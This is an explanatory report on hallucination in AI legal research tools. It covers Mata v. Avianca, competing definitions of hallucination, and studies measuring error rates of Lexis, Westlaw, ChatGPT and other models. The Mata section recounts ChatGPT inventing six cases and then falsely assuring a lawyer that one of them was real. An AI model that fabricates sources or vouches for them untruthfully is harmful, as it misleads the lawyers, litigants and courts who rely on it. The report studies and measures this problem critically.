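# Hallucination rates and disclosure of known limitations in AI tools for legal research

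## What are AI legal research tools, and what counts as a hallucination?

AI legal research tools are programs that answer legal questions in ordinary prose and cite cases, statutes and other authorities in support. Legal publishers sell some of them to lawyers, and both lawyers and people who represent themselves use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for the same purpose. All of these tools run on large language models, which can produce hallucinations. A hallucination is an answer that misstates the law or a source, or wrongly cites a source as support for a claim. The narrowest kind is a fabricated authority, meaning a cited case, statute or quotation that does not exist. Fabricated authorities became widely known in 2023 through a New York lawsuit against an airline.

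### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyers wanted to reply that Avianca's bankruptcy had "tolled", or paused, the deadline. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) recounts how one of them, Steven Schwartz, researched that argument. Schwartz practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT and thought it was a kind of super search engine.

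His first prompt was to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Convention. ChatGPT returned general statements but no cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated some. He worded each of these prompts as if helpful cases existed, instead of asking neutrally whether bankruptcy pauses the deadline.

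Six of the decisions in the resulting brief did not exist. The most prominent, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number and a panel of three real judges, though one sat on a different court of appeals. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The decision starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, changes to a complaint by Anish Varghese that he could not board an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion.

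Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers responded that they could not find most of the cases. Judge Castel could not find them either and ordered copies. Schwartz and LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and it replied that the case was real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In *Affidavit*, Schwartz (2023) swore that he had been unaware that the chatbot's content could be false. Castel did not fully accept the lawyers' account, because Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and had not said so.

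The judge imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. In finding bad faith, he relied heavily on how the lawyers behaved after the challenge. He wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. On the same day he dismissed Mata's suit, holding that, contrary to the invented cases, nothing can pause the Convention's time limit.

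### Cases, holdings and citators

In common-law systems, such as those of the United States and England, earlier judicial decisions are a source of law. A lawyer who says that bankruptcy pauses a deadline has to cite a decision in which a court ruled that it does, preferably a court whose rulings bind the judge hearing the matter. One case can establish a point of law, but it takes a body of cases to develop it, as the law librarian Joshua Levine (2026) explains in *Cases*. The holding, the legal point the court decided, is what counts in each case. A judge's passing remarks are not binding, and a dissenting judge's opinion is not the court's ruling.

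A legal citation identifies a decision and where it is published. ChatGPT cited *Varghese* as "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", which means a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, at page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. Anyone with the volume can check the citation, which actually leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of another court. Lawyers often add a pincite, the exact page or paragraph that supports the statement.

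A real case may also have lost its authority, so lawyers check it with a citator, a service that shows whether later courts have overruled or questioned a decision. The two leading citators are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters. *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that the software company Filevine launched an AI-built rival in September 2026. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York sanctioned Mata's lawyers. Westlaw's copy of that order carries a yellow KeyCite flag because a federal court in Wyoming "distinguished" it in February 2025, meaning that the Wyoming court found its own case different enough not to follow it.

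Developers train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model writes an answer by making that prediction over and over. When a user asks for a case, the model produces text in the form of a case, but this process itself does not include looking up cases in a database.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a tool first searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives those passages to a language model along with the question. The model writes its answer from both. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an open-book exam. If a user asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model working alone generates a year based on its training, and for an obscure case that year may be plausible but wrong. A RAG system looks the case up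 first. However, the search can return the wrong documents, and the model can misinterpret relevant ones.

### The products in late 2026

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long held most of the American legal research market. LexisNexis sells Lexis+ with Protégé, which was called Lexis+ AI until February 2026, according to the company's product page, *Lexis+ with Protégé*. On 27 October 2026, the company announced an expansion that makes legal content, court dockets, news, analytics and a law firm's own documents available through a single prompt box, according to The Legal Wire's *What’s behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026). Thomson Reuters sells a competing product, CoCounsel Legal, which it describes as grounded in content from Westlaw and Practical Law, its library of lawyer-written guidance. In late October, Neilson (2026) reported in *New CoCounsel capability puts global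 research into one place* that CoCounsel Legal was adding research material from more than 100 countries and territories.

The AI developers now offer legal products too. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counts four in five months: Anthropic's Claude for Legal in May, Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal in August, OpenAI's Astra for Law in September and Microsoft's Copilot for Legal on 15 October. Each combines ready-made legal skills with connections to specialist products. Microsoft's partners include Bloomberg Law and Descrybe for research, and the legal AI companies Harvey and Legora. Chatbots that answer from memory have become harder to distinguish from legal products that search a database, because the same chat window may now do either, depending on what the user has connected.

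Product names also change faster than studies appear. Magesh and colleagues finished testing Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools in April 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that Protégé dates from January 2025 and the current CoCounsel from August 2025, so the study's results describe their predecessors.

### Competing definitions

People in the field disagree about what counts as a hallucination, so a tool can have no hallucinations under one definition and many under another.

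Vendors have tended to define hallucination narrowly. Magesh and colleagues describe an interview in which a Thomson Reuters executive seemed to reserve the word for invented cases, statutes and regulations. They also cite a press release in which another executive applied it to answers that are plausible "but are completely false". LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which Magesh and colleagues read as promising only that the links lead to real documents. They object that a tool could meet this standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*. Judges sometimes use the word narrowly too. In a 2026 decision that LLRX quotes, a federal appeals court used "hallucinations" only for fictitious cases, though it also faulted a lawyer whose AI-assisted briefs cited real cases with false quotations.

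LexisNexis has since widened its claim. Its October 2026 release includes Shepard's Verify, which helps lawyers assess quotations and whether a cited authority supports the proposition attached to it, according to the company's announcement in Legal Futures' *As lawyers face AI switching overload* (2026). A month later, the company's Chief AI Officer wrote in WebWire's *Legal AI in 2027* that knowing a case is still good law is only the start, and that lawyers also need the specific holding that fits their client's facts. This standard is much closer to the researchers' view of the problem than checking that a link works.

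Magesh and colleagues score each answer for correctness. An answer is correct if it is true and relevant, incorrect if it contains any false information, and a refusal if the tool declines to answer or says nothing relevant. They also score correct answers for groundedness, which is whether the answer cites sources that support it. For example, if someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges* is correct and grounded. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case on police warnings, is correct but misgrounded, because the case is real but does not support the statement. "Yes" with no citation is correct but ungrounded. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They class ungrounded answers and refusals as incomplete, because these assert nothing false.

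They consider misgrounded answers potentially more dangerous than invented cases. In one of their examples, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" test and a link to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That case is real and no court has overturned it, so a lawyer who ran it through a citator might well have been reassured. But the answer relied on a passage in *Reynolds* describing the test's source, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

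A broad definition of hallucination requires someone to judge each answer, which is much more subjective than checking whether a case exists. When a second person relabelled answers from the study as correct, incomplete or hallucinated, the two sets of labels agreed 85.4% of the time. That is respectable for legal work, but it leaves about one answer in seven open to dispute.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) uses court decisions and filings to identify five types of error in individual citations. These types can occur together.

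| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | No real case matches the citation | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
| Mismatched name | The name and the reference belong to different cases | A Pennsylvania lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the Westlaw number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Wrong pincite | The case is right and the page is wrong | Page 511 in place of page 514, a change that the researchers made to a real brief |
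| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the case | A plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* a line about courts policing themselves |
| Misstated holding | The case does not support the proposition | A Pennsylvania lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule on pleading defamation that the decision does not contain |

The filings in *Mata* contained at least four of the five. *Varghese* did not exist. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is the name of a real Supreme Court decision, but the citation given for it led to a case about the Miccosukee Tribe. *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* is real but does not contain the words that the fake opinion quoted from it. *In re Rimstat* is also real, but it was cited as authority on bankruptcy and concerns sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. Checking only whether the cases existed would not have caught the last two errors.

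Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) give the most demanding definition in *Position*. They argue that evaluators should ask whether the cited authority licenses the claim, which they call legal warrant. It has five conditions: the source exists, it supports the proposition, it applies in the court and circumstances at hand, it is current on the relevant date, and it has the legal status that the answer gives it. In their example, a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. A tool replies yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The rule is real, concerns civil appeals and sets a 30-day limit, but the next subparagraph sets the limit at 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The same answer would have been a sound starting point if the opponent had been a private company.

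Magesh and colleagues would also count that answer as a hallucination, because it is false. The warrant test also separates a rule that does not exist from one that does not apply, and it covers how a tool should respond when authority is missing or the question is confused. The test is still more a proposal than a measurement tool. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried it on 18 short answers to six questions, all of which they wrote themselves. The trial shows that an answer can pass a citation check and still fail the warrant test, but not how often real products give such answers.

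### One answer under each definition

One failure that Magesh and colleagues describe is Lexis+ AI's answer to the question "What are some notable opinions written by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten?" Wilgarten is fictional, which makes this a false-premise question, and a good answer has to reject the premise. Lexis+ AI instead returned *Luther v. Locke*, a January 2010 decision from the Eastern District of Virginia, with its LEXIS number and a statement that the plaintiff had mishandled an appeal from a ruling by Judge Ellis.

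*Luther v. Locke* is a real decision, written by Judge Brinkema. An earlier ruling by Judge Ellis was part of its background, which probably explains why the answer mentioned Ellis. The decision is hardly notable, because the court did not publish it and only one later decision outside its own litigation has cited it.

The answer is not a hallucination under the narrow vendor definition, because its citation leads to a real document. It arguably isn't one even under the press-release wording, "completely false", because the case, the court and the dispute are partly right. Magesh and colleagues count it as a hallucination based on correctness alone, since they score groundedness only for correct answers.

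The Wilgarten answer fits less neatly into the taxonomy of Liu and colleagues. The case is real and the answer gives no pincite or quotation to check, so only the fifth type remains, a real case that does not support what the answer says about it. Even that fit is loose, because the false statement is about who wrote the opinion, not what the court held. When Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT models hallucinate, they counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names, so they would have counted the Wilgarten citation as good. They state that their count is a lower bound.

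Under the warrant test, the source exists but does not support the claim. The answer also commits what Taranukhin and Shwartz call false-premise compliance, because it should have said that no Judge Wilgarten appears in the records. The test covers only consequential claims. For tools aimed at lawyers, Taranukhin and Shwartz treat a claim as consequential if it would need authority in a legal memorandum. A statement that a named judge wrote a named opinion plausibly would, even if the authorship of an old opinion seldom changes anyone's legal position.

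### Claims, citations and answers

Even people who agree on a definition can report very different hallucination rates for the same tool, because they may count different units. Magesh and colleagues count whole answers, so one false sentence makes an answer count as a hallucination even if the rest is true. Liu and colleagues count citations, and Taranukhin and Shwartz propose counting consequential claims.

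Suppose that 2% of a tool's claims are false, that each answer contains ten claims, and that errors are independent, meaning that one false claim doesn't change the chance of another. The chance that all ten claims are true is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so about 18% of answers contain at least one false claim even though only 2% of claims are false. In general, with an error rate of *p* per claim and *n* claims per answer, the share of answers with at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

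In practice, errors probably cluster rather than occur independently, as in the Wilgarten answer, where one false premise made several statements false. If every error fell in answers that were entirely false, only 2% of answers would be affected. If no answer contained more than one error, the figure would be 20%. So 18% is near the top of the possible range, and a tool whose errors cluster will have a lower error rate per answer than the formula predicts. Converting a published rate per statement to a rate per answer, or the reverse, requires knowing how the errors are distributed across answers.

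Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. At the same 2% error rate per claim, going from ten claims to twenty raises the share of flawed answers from 18% to 33%. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each legal document than older ones. Newer models could therefore produce more documents with at least one false citation even if the error rate per citation stayed the same.

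The hallucination rate also depends on whether it counts abstentions, where a tool declines to answer or says it does not know. If a tool declines 60 of 100 questions and answers 10 of the other 40 falsely, its hallucination rate is 10% of all questions but 25% of the questions it answers.

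## How often do these tools get the law wrong?

Published hallucination rates for legal questions range from about 1% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers asked and how they counted errors, so each figure should come with the product tested, the date and the unit counted. The best-known study of tools sold to lawyers dates from spring 2024, and most newer research covers general chatbots.

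### Models answering from memory

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose language models about American case law. The models had no legal database to search. Magesh and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that study, put the average hallucination rates at 58% to 82%.

In one task, Dahl and colleagues gave a model a case's citation and year and asked for its main holding. They compared two answers and counted a hallucination if they were inconsistent, so they missed any mistake the model repeated. Liu and colleagues later took one answer for each of 300 cases from this task, choosing answers labelled free of hallucination where they could. Of the 300 answers, 115 had that label. When they checked the answers on Westlaw, only 42 were correct.

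Developers have since replaced those models with much stronger ones. The figures remain useful as a baseline for tools that search before they answer.

### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three products that search legal material. They registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before the evaluation, so that they could not later drop the ones with inconvenient results. The questions fell into four groups:

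- 80 were general research questions, including some from practice papers for the bar exam.
- 70 turned on a particular court or date. One asked whether the Sixth Circuit requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 had a false premise. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels.

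The researchers pasted each question into Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI between 22 March and 22 April 2024. They tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also a Thomson Reuters product, between 23 and 27 May. For comparison, they put the same questions to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, without search. They told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. They did this to make its answers comparable with those of the legal tools, but the instruction may also have led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

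Three people graded the answers by hand, and a fourth, working only from the written criteria, regraded 48 of them. The two sets of grades agreed on 85.4% of those answers. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, so Magesh and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*), where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa of 0.77 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the answers, and that the graders' agreement beyond chance was roughly three quarters of the maximum possible.

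The last column below shows hallucinated answers as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers combined. It leaves out incomplete answers, meaning refusals and correct answers without citations.

| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
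| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated in about 43% of its answers. All three legal products hallucinated less often, but Ask Practical Law AI did so largely because it gave no direct answer in many cases. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct answers, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI was clearly better than both Thomson Reuters products.

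With 202 questions, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI and between six and seven for Westlaw. The gap between the two tools is too large to be explained by chance in which similar questions were chosen, though a gap of three or four points could have been.

The tools were more accurate on trick questions, which contain a false premise, than on the kinds of question lawyers actually research, so the trick questions probably did not inflate the hallucination rates. Part of the difference comes from lenient grading, because the researchers also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources, but only on false-premise questions. Still, the tools plainly had trouble with ordinary legal research. Hallucination rates were high on general questions, such as those from the bar exam, and slightly higher on questions tied to a court or date.

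Some of the errors would have been serious in practice. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about loan collateral to the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*, in which the Court held the opposite. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, citing the decision in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck it down.

Other errors were less serious. Ask Practical Law AI wrote that courts commonly admit a dying person's statement in homicide prosecutions, but that the rule could in theory apply to any case. The federal rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases. Relying on that answer would not have hurt a lawyer with a homicide case, but it might have hurt one defending a robbery charge. The hallucination rate counts all these errors equally.

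The 17% figure for Lexis+ AI comes from questions that Magesh and colleagues chose because they were hard, since those are where lawyers most need research. They say they did not set out to estimate how often the tool would get a law firm's everyday questions wrong, and only the vendors know what customers really ask. They wanted to test the claim that retrieval had solved hallucination, and a rate well below 17% would have been enough to refute it.

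### The dispute over Thomson Reuters's product

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, had no results for Westlaw. It compared Lexis+ AI, a general research tool, with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters's own guides, checklists and articles. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reported that month that critics called the comparison unfair.

One of the study's published examples was the question "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" She did not dissent, and Ask Practical Law AI failed to correct the mistake. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked Westlaw's tool the same question, and it answered correctly. LawNext also noted that the study challenged a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero". He had been talking about the Westlaw product, which the researchers had not tested, and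 was using "hallucinations" in the narrow sense of made-up authorities.

Thomson Reuters replied that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research in primary law, meaning cases and statutes. It also said that researchers should work with the industry to set benchmarks and definitions. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, answered that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The comparison was lopsided as a result of those refusals. The published article adds that Thomson Reuters marketed the Practical Law database for general legal research.

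Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool, and they reran the test to get the Westlaw figures in the table. The results confirmed that the tool was much better at answering legal questions than the product the company had called unsuitable, with 42% of answers accurate against 20%. But it also hallucinated about twice as often.

Westlaw's higher rate is partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. If errors were independent and both Westlaw and Lexis+ AI made them at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's rate would rise from 17% to about 26% at Westlaw's length. By this rough estimate, length accounts for about half of the gap between the two products.

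LexisNexis also objected to the findings. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the researchers had never contacted the company and that the company's own analysis indicated a much lower hallucination rate, though LawNext printed no figure from that analysis. Pfeifer also said that an upgrade released in late April 2024, after the testing, addressed many of the problems.

Magesh and colleagues accept that their results do not cover the upgraded version, and they noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during testing. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who quotes the 17% figure in LexisNexis's favour today.

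### AI products against lawyers

A rate such as 17% is hard to judge without knowing how often lawyers make similar mistakes. Vals AI's *VLAIR* report, published in October 2025, compares lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Its results include no LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products.

Law firms including Reed Smith, Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions on American law, with model answers. Vals AI collected the products' responses in the first three weeks of July 2025. ChatGPT could search the web. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any research tools except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people graded each response, and a third checked any score of zero.

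Half of the overall score was for accuracy, 40% for citing relevant and valid sources, and 10% for being clear enough to send to a colleague or client. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialist products scored between 78% and 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialist products differed from ChatGPT mainly on sources, where they averaged six points more.

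The 80% accuracy figure for these products is an average of graded scores, so it does not mean that they hallucinated a fifth of the time. If graders give 60 answers out of 100 full marks and the other 40 half marks, the average is 80%, yet 40 answers have something wrong or missing. The average is also 80% if 80 answers get full marks and 20 get zero, and some of those 20 may be blank. An answer can lose marks for leaving something out, which is not a hallucination. A long answer with one false sentence might keep most of its marks, although Magesh and colleagues would count it as hallucinated.

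The scoring also treats abstention differently. Counsel Stack returned nothing on four questions and Midpage on three, because of technical faults. On other questions, Midpage and ChatGPT each reported eight times that they could not find the right documents, and Alexi did so twice. ChatGPT tended to answer from its own knowledge anyway, which sometimes earned it partial marks. A lawyer who needs a source might prefer a tool that gives no answer when it can't find the right documents.

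The lawyers' score of 69% does not show that they stated the law falsely more often than the AI products did. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks because their answers were shorter and could miss points listed in the law firms' model answers. The lawyers also received fewer zeros than the AI products.

Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions (75%) by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points when they did better. These margins do not fit the overall scores, because they imply an average AI lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), while the actual lead was between 5 and 9 points. The margins probably come from a different comparison, so the overall scores are safer to rely on.

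The questions specified where to look, for example "Search federal case law to answer this question", so the test did not fully measure whether a product could choose its own sources. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction, but there were only 14 such questions, and ChatGPT's score did not fall. Vals AI dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products had identified the mistake.

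The study may have favoured the products, because vendors could withdraw before publication, which might have kept poor results out, and at least one of the participants was a Vals AI customer. Even so, because people graded the answers blind, the study is good evidence that by mid-2025 some AI products could match or beat lawyers working without AI on self-contained research questions. It does not show how many of the products' answers contained a false statement.

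### False citations in eight versions of ChatGPT

People who represent themselves in court often use a free chatbot instead of a specialist product. Liu and colleagues tested eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They collected court filings that contained AI hallucinations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman pay court fees, and includes her income, debts and reasons for suing.

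Liu and colleagues gave every model the same 92 prompts, and the resulting documents contained more than 8,000 case citations. They looked up the citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference.

About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for early versions of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The increase from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 was statistically significant (p = 0.001) under bootstrapping, which redraws samples from the data many times to see how much a result varies.

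A legal document usually cites several cases, so its chance of containing a false citation is higher than the error rate per citation. If each prompt produced one document per model, the average was about 11 citations per document. At that length, and if errors were independent, about 53% of documents would contain at least one false citation at GPT-5.1's error rate of 6.57%, compared with about 13% at the 2024 low. Both percentages would be lower if errors were concentrated in the same documents, while accounting for the newer models' longer lists of citations would raise the one for GPT-5.1.

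Liu and colleagues show that progress was not steady, but their data do not support their conclusion that better models alone will not fix the problem.

All eight models come from one company and were free defaults rather than the strongest models available to paying users. The series stops at GPT-5.1. The rate of false citations reached a low point and then rose, but that is weak evidence of a lasting trend, and GPT-5.1's rate was still about a quarter of GPT-3.5's.

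The models also cited different kinds of cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105. Citing less famous cases may make an argument better tailored but also raise the risk of error. Part of any change in the error rate may therefore come from a change in which cases the models cite.

The meaning of the 6.57% figure also depends on whether ChatGPT could search the web, which the researchers do not specify in their description of the experiment. If it could not, the figure measures GPT-5.1's memory and reveals little about a chatbot that looks cases up. If it could, the result is more worrying, because the model still produced false citations when it had the means to check them.

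The researchers also point to the growing number of court filings with false citations, of which they identified more than 1,000. That number depends on how many people use AI to write filings and how often anyone checks, so it can rise even while the tools improve. It is still good evidence for the more modest claim that better models had not yet reduced the total burden on courts.

### Newer models, with and without web search

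More recent evidence suggests that stronger models make fewer errors, but still a great many. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models from several companies in conversations about law, medicine, research papers and programming. Most of the legal questions came from Magesh and colleagues' set. One asks whether, at a mechanic's trial for assault, a witness may testify that the mechanic said the night before the crime that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away.

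After each answer, another language model wrote a follow-up question, so every conversation had three rounds. The prompts required the tested models to cite a source for each factual claim. An AI judge then sampled five claims per answer, searched the web for the cited sources and read them. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source did not exist or did not support the claim.

On the legal questions, the rates were as follows. They are shares of claims, not of answers.

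| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2, without extended reasoning | 46.4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | not tested |

Newer and larger models generally did better. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, had a rate of 77.3%, and GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5. These differences are evidence against reading the ChatGPT trend as a sign that progress has stopped. Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.2, but more reasoning did not always lower its rate further. The rate was 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting.

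Web search reduced hallucinations less on legal questions than on medical or research ones. It cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 84.0% to 29.6% on questions about research papers, but only from 44.8% to 33.0% on legal questions. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a slightly higher rate on legal questions with search than without, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

These rates are very high, but there are reasons to doubt that they translate directly into bad legal advice. At 33% per claim, about 86% of answers with five independent claims would contain a hallucination. In 2024, GPT-4 hallucinated in about 43% of its answers to many of the same questions. Opus 4.5 with web search is unlikely to have been twice as unreliable as GPT-4 without it, so the two studies probably measured different things.

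Fan and colleagues tested individual claims against the sources cited for them, so a correct statement of law failed if the cited page did not contain it. Magesh and colleagues also penalised bad citations, but looked only at an answer's key propositions. In legal conversations, the error rate tended to rise in later rounds of follow-up questions, as models built on their own earlier mistakes and repeated some of the same bad references.

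The AI judge is another source of uncertainty. Two human annotators checked its work on more than 120 claims. Its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched theirs 87.9% of the time, close to the 92.5% agreement between the annotators. But all of those claims were about research papers, and the researchers do not report the same comparison for legal claims, where deciding what a case stands for takes legal training. Some court decisions are also available only through paid databases, so the judge may have marked correct claims as unsupported because it could not access the source.

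The comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates because the same judge evaluated every model. They show that newer generations clearly improve on older ones but still have difficulty matching legal claims to sources. These figures do not apply to the models that have since succeeded GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5.

### The same problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

The results so far mostly concern American law. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are equally accurate about the law elsewhere. They took 100 problems from a Reddit legal advice forum, covering housing, employment, family law, and crime and traffic. They rewrote each problem to remove any hint of location, then asked the models about it as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney.

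The researchers tested three models from late 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each question, the models had to give an answer, cite the relevant section of the law, and summarise that section. Because the models' responses varied, the researchers asked every question ten times and graded the most common response. Two qualified lawyers compared the summaries with the law itself.

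One study separated minor errors from major ones. In one question, a tenant in Los Angeles had been waiting 45 days to get a deposit back. The model correctly stated that California landlords have 21 days to return it but cited the wrong subsection, which counted as a minor error. In another, a defendant in Sydney was thinking of fleeing before a final court date. The model cited a section as letting the court issue an arrest warrant, but that section deals with offenders who want to challenge the cancellation of their parole or a similar order. This counted as a major error.

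| Place | All hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

These are shares of the responses from all three models combined. The differences between places are too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4o had the widest gap in major errors, with 13% for Los Angeles, 40% for London and 38% for Sydney. An error rate measured on American questions could therefore badly mislead an English lawyer or tenant.

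Only 0.5% of responses cited a statute or other law that did not exist. In the other hallucinations, the law was real but the cited section did not exist or the summary was wrong. Someone who checked only that the law existed would have missed nearly all of the hallucinations.

Error rates also varied by subject. Housing questions had the highest, at 65% across the three cities and 79% in Sydney. The models cited the New South Wales Residential Tenancies Act 32 times and got it wrong every time. When they cited Australia's federal employment law, the Fair Work Act, they were wrong 39% of the time.

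Curran and colleagues suggest that models are less reliable on the law of smaller jurisdictions because less text about it appears online. That is plausible, but a comparison of three cities is not enough to establish it. The way a place organises its law may also matter, because a model has fewer ways to pick the wrong law when there are fewer to choose from. California puts much of its law into a few large codes, and the models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 78 for London.

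The study also shows how abstentions can change a ranking. Curran and colleagues rank GPT-4o first of the three models, with a hallucination rate of 52%, followed by Gemini at 53% and Claude at 56%. But Gemini answered that no written law applied in 75 of its 300 responses, compared with ten for GPT-4o and one for Claude. Without those responses, Gemini falls to last place with a rate of 71%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude.

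### Why the figures do not form a ranking

| Study | What it tested | Date of test or models | Unit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | General models answering from memory | Published 2024 | Answer | 58% to 82% hallucinated |
| Magesh and colleagues | Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI, GPT-4 | March to May 2024 | Answer | 17%, 33%, 17% and about 43% hallucinated |
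| Curran and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Late 2024 | Summary of a law | 45% hallucinated for Los Angeles, 55% for London, 61% for Sydney |
| Vals AI | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage, ChatGPT, lawyers | July 2025 | Graded answer | AI scored 74% to 78%, lawyers 69%; no hallucination rate |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight free ChatGPT models | Late 2023 to late 2025 | Citation | About 25% false for GPT-3.5, 1.23% at the lowest, 6.57% for GPT-5.1 |
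| Fan and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and others | Published February 2026 | Claim with a citation | 33% to 36% hallucinated with web search |

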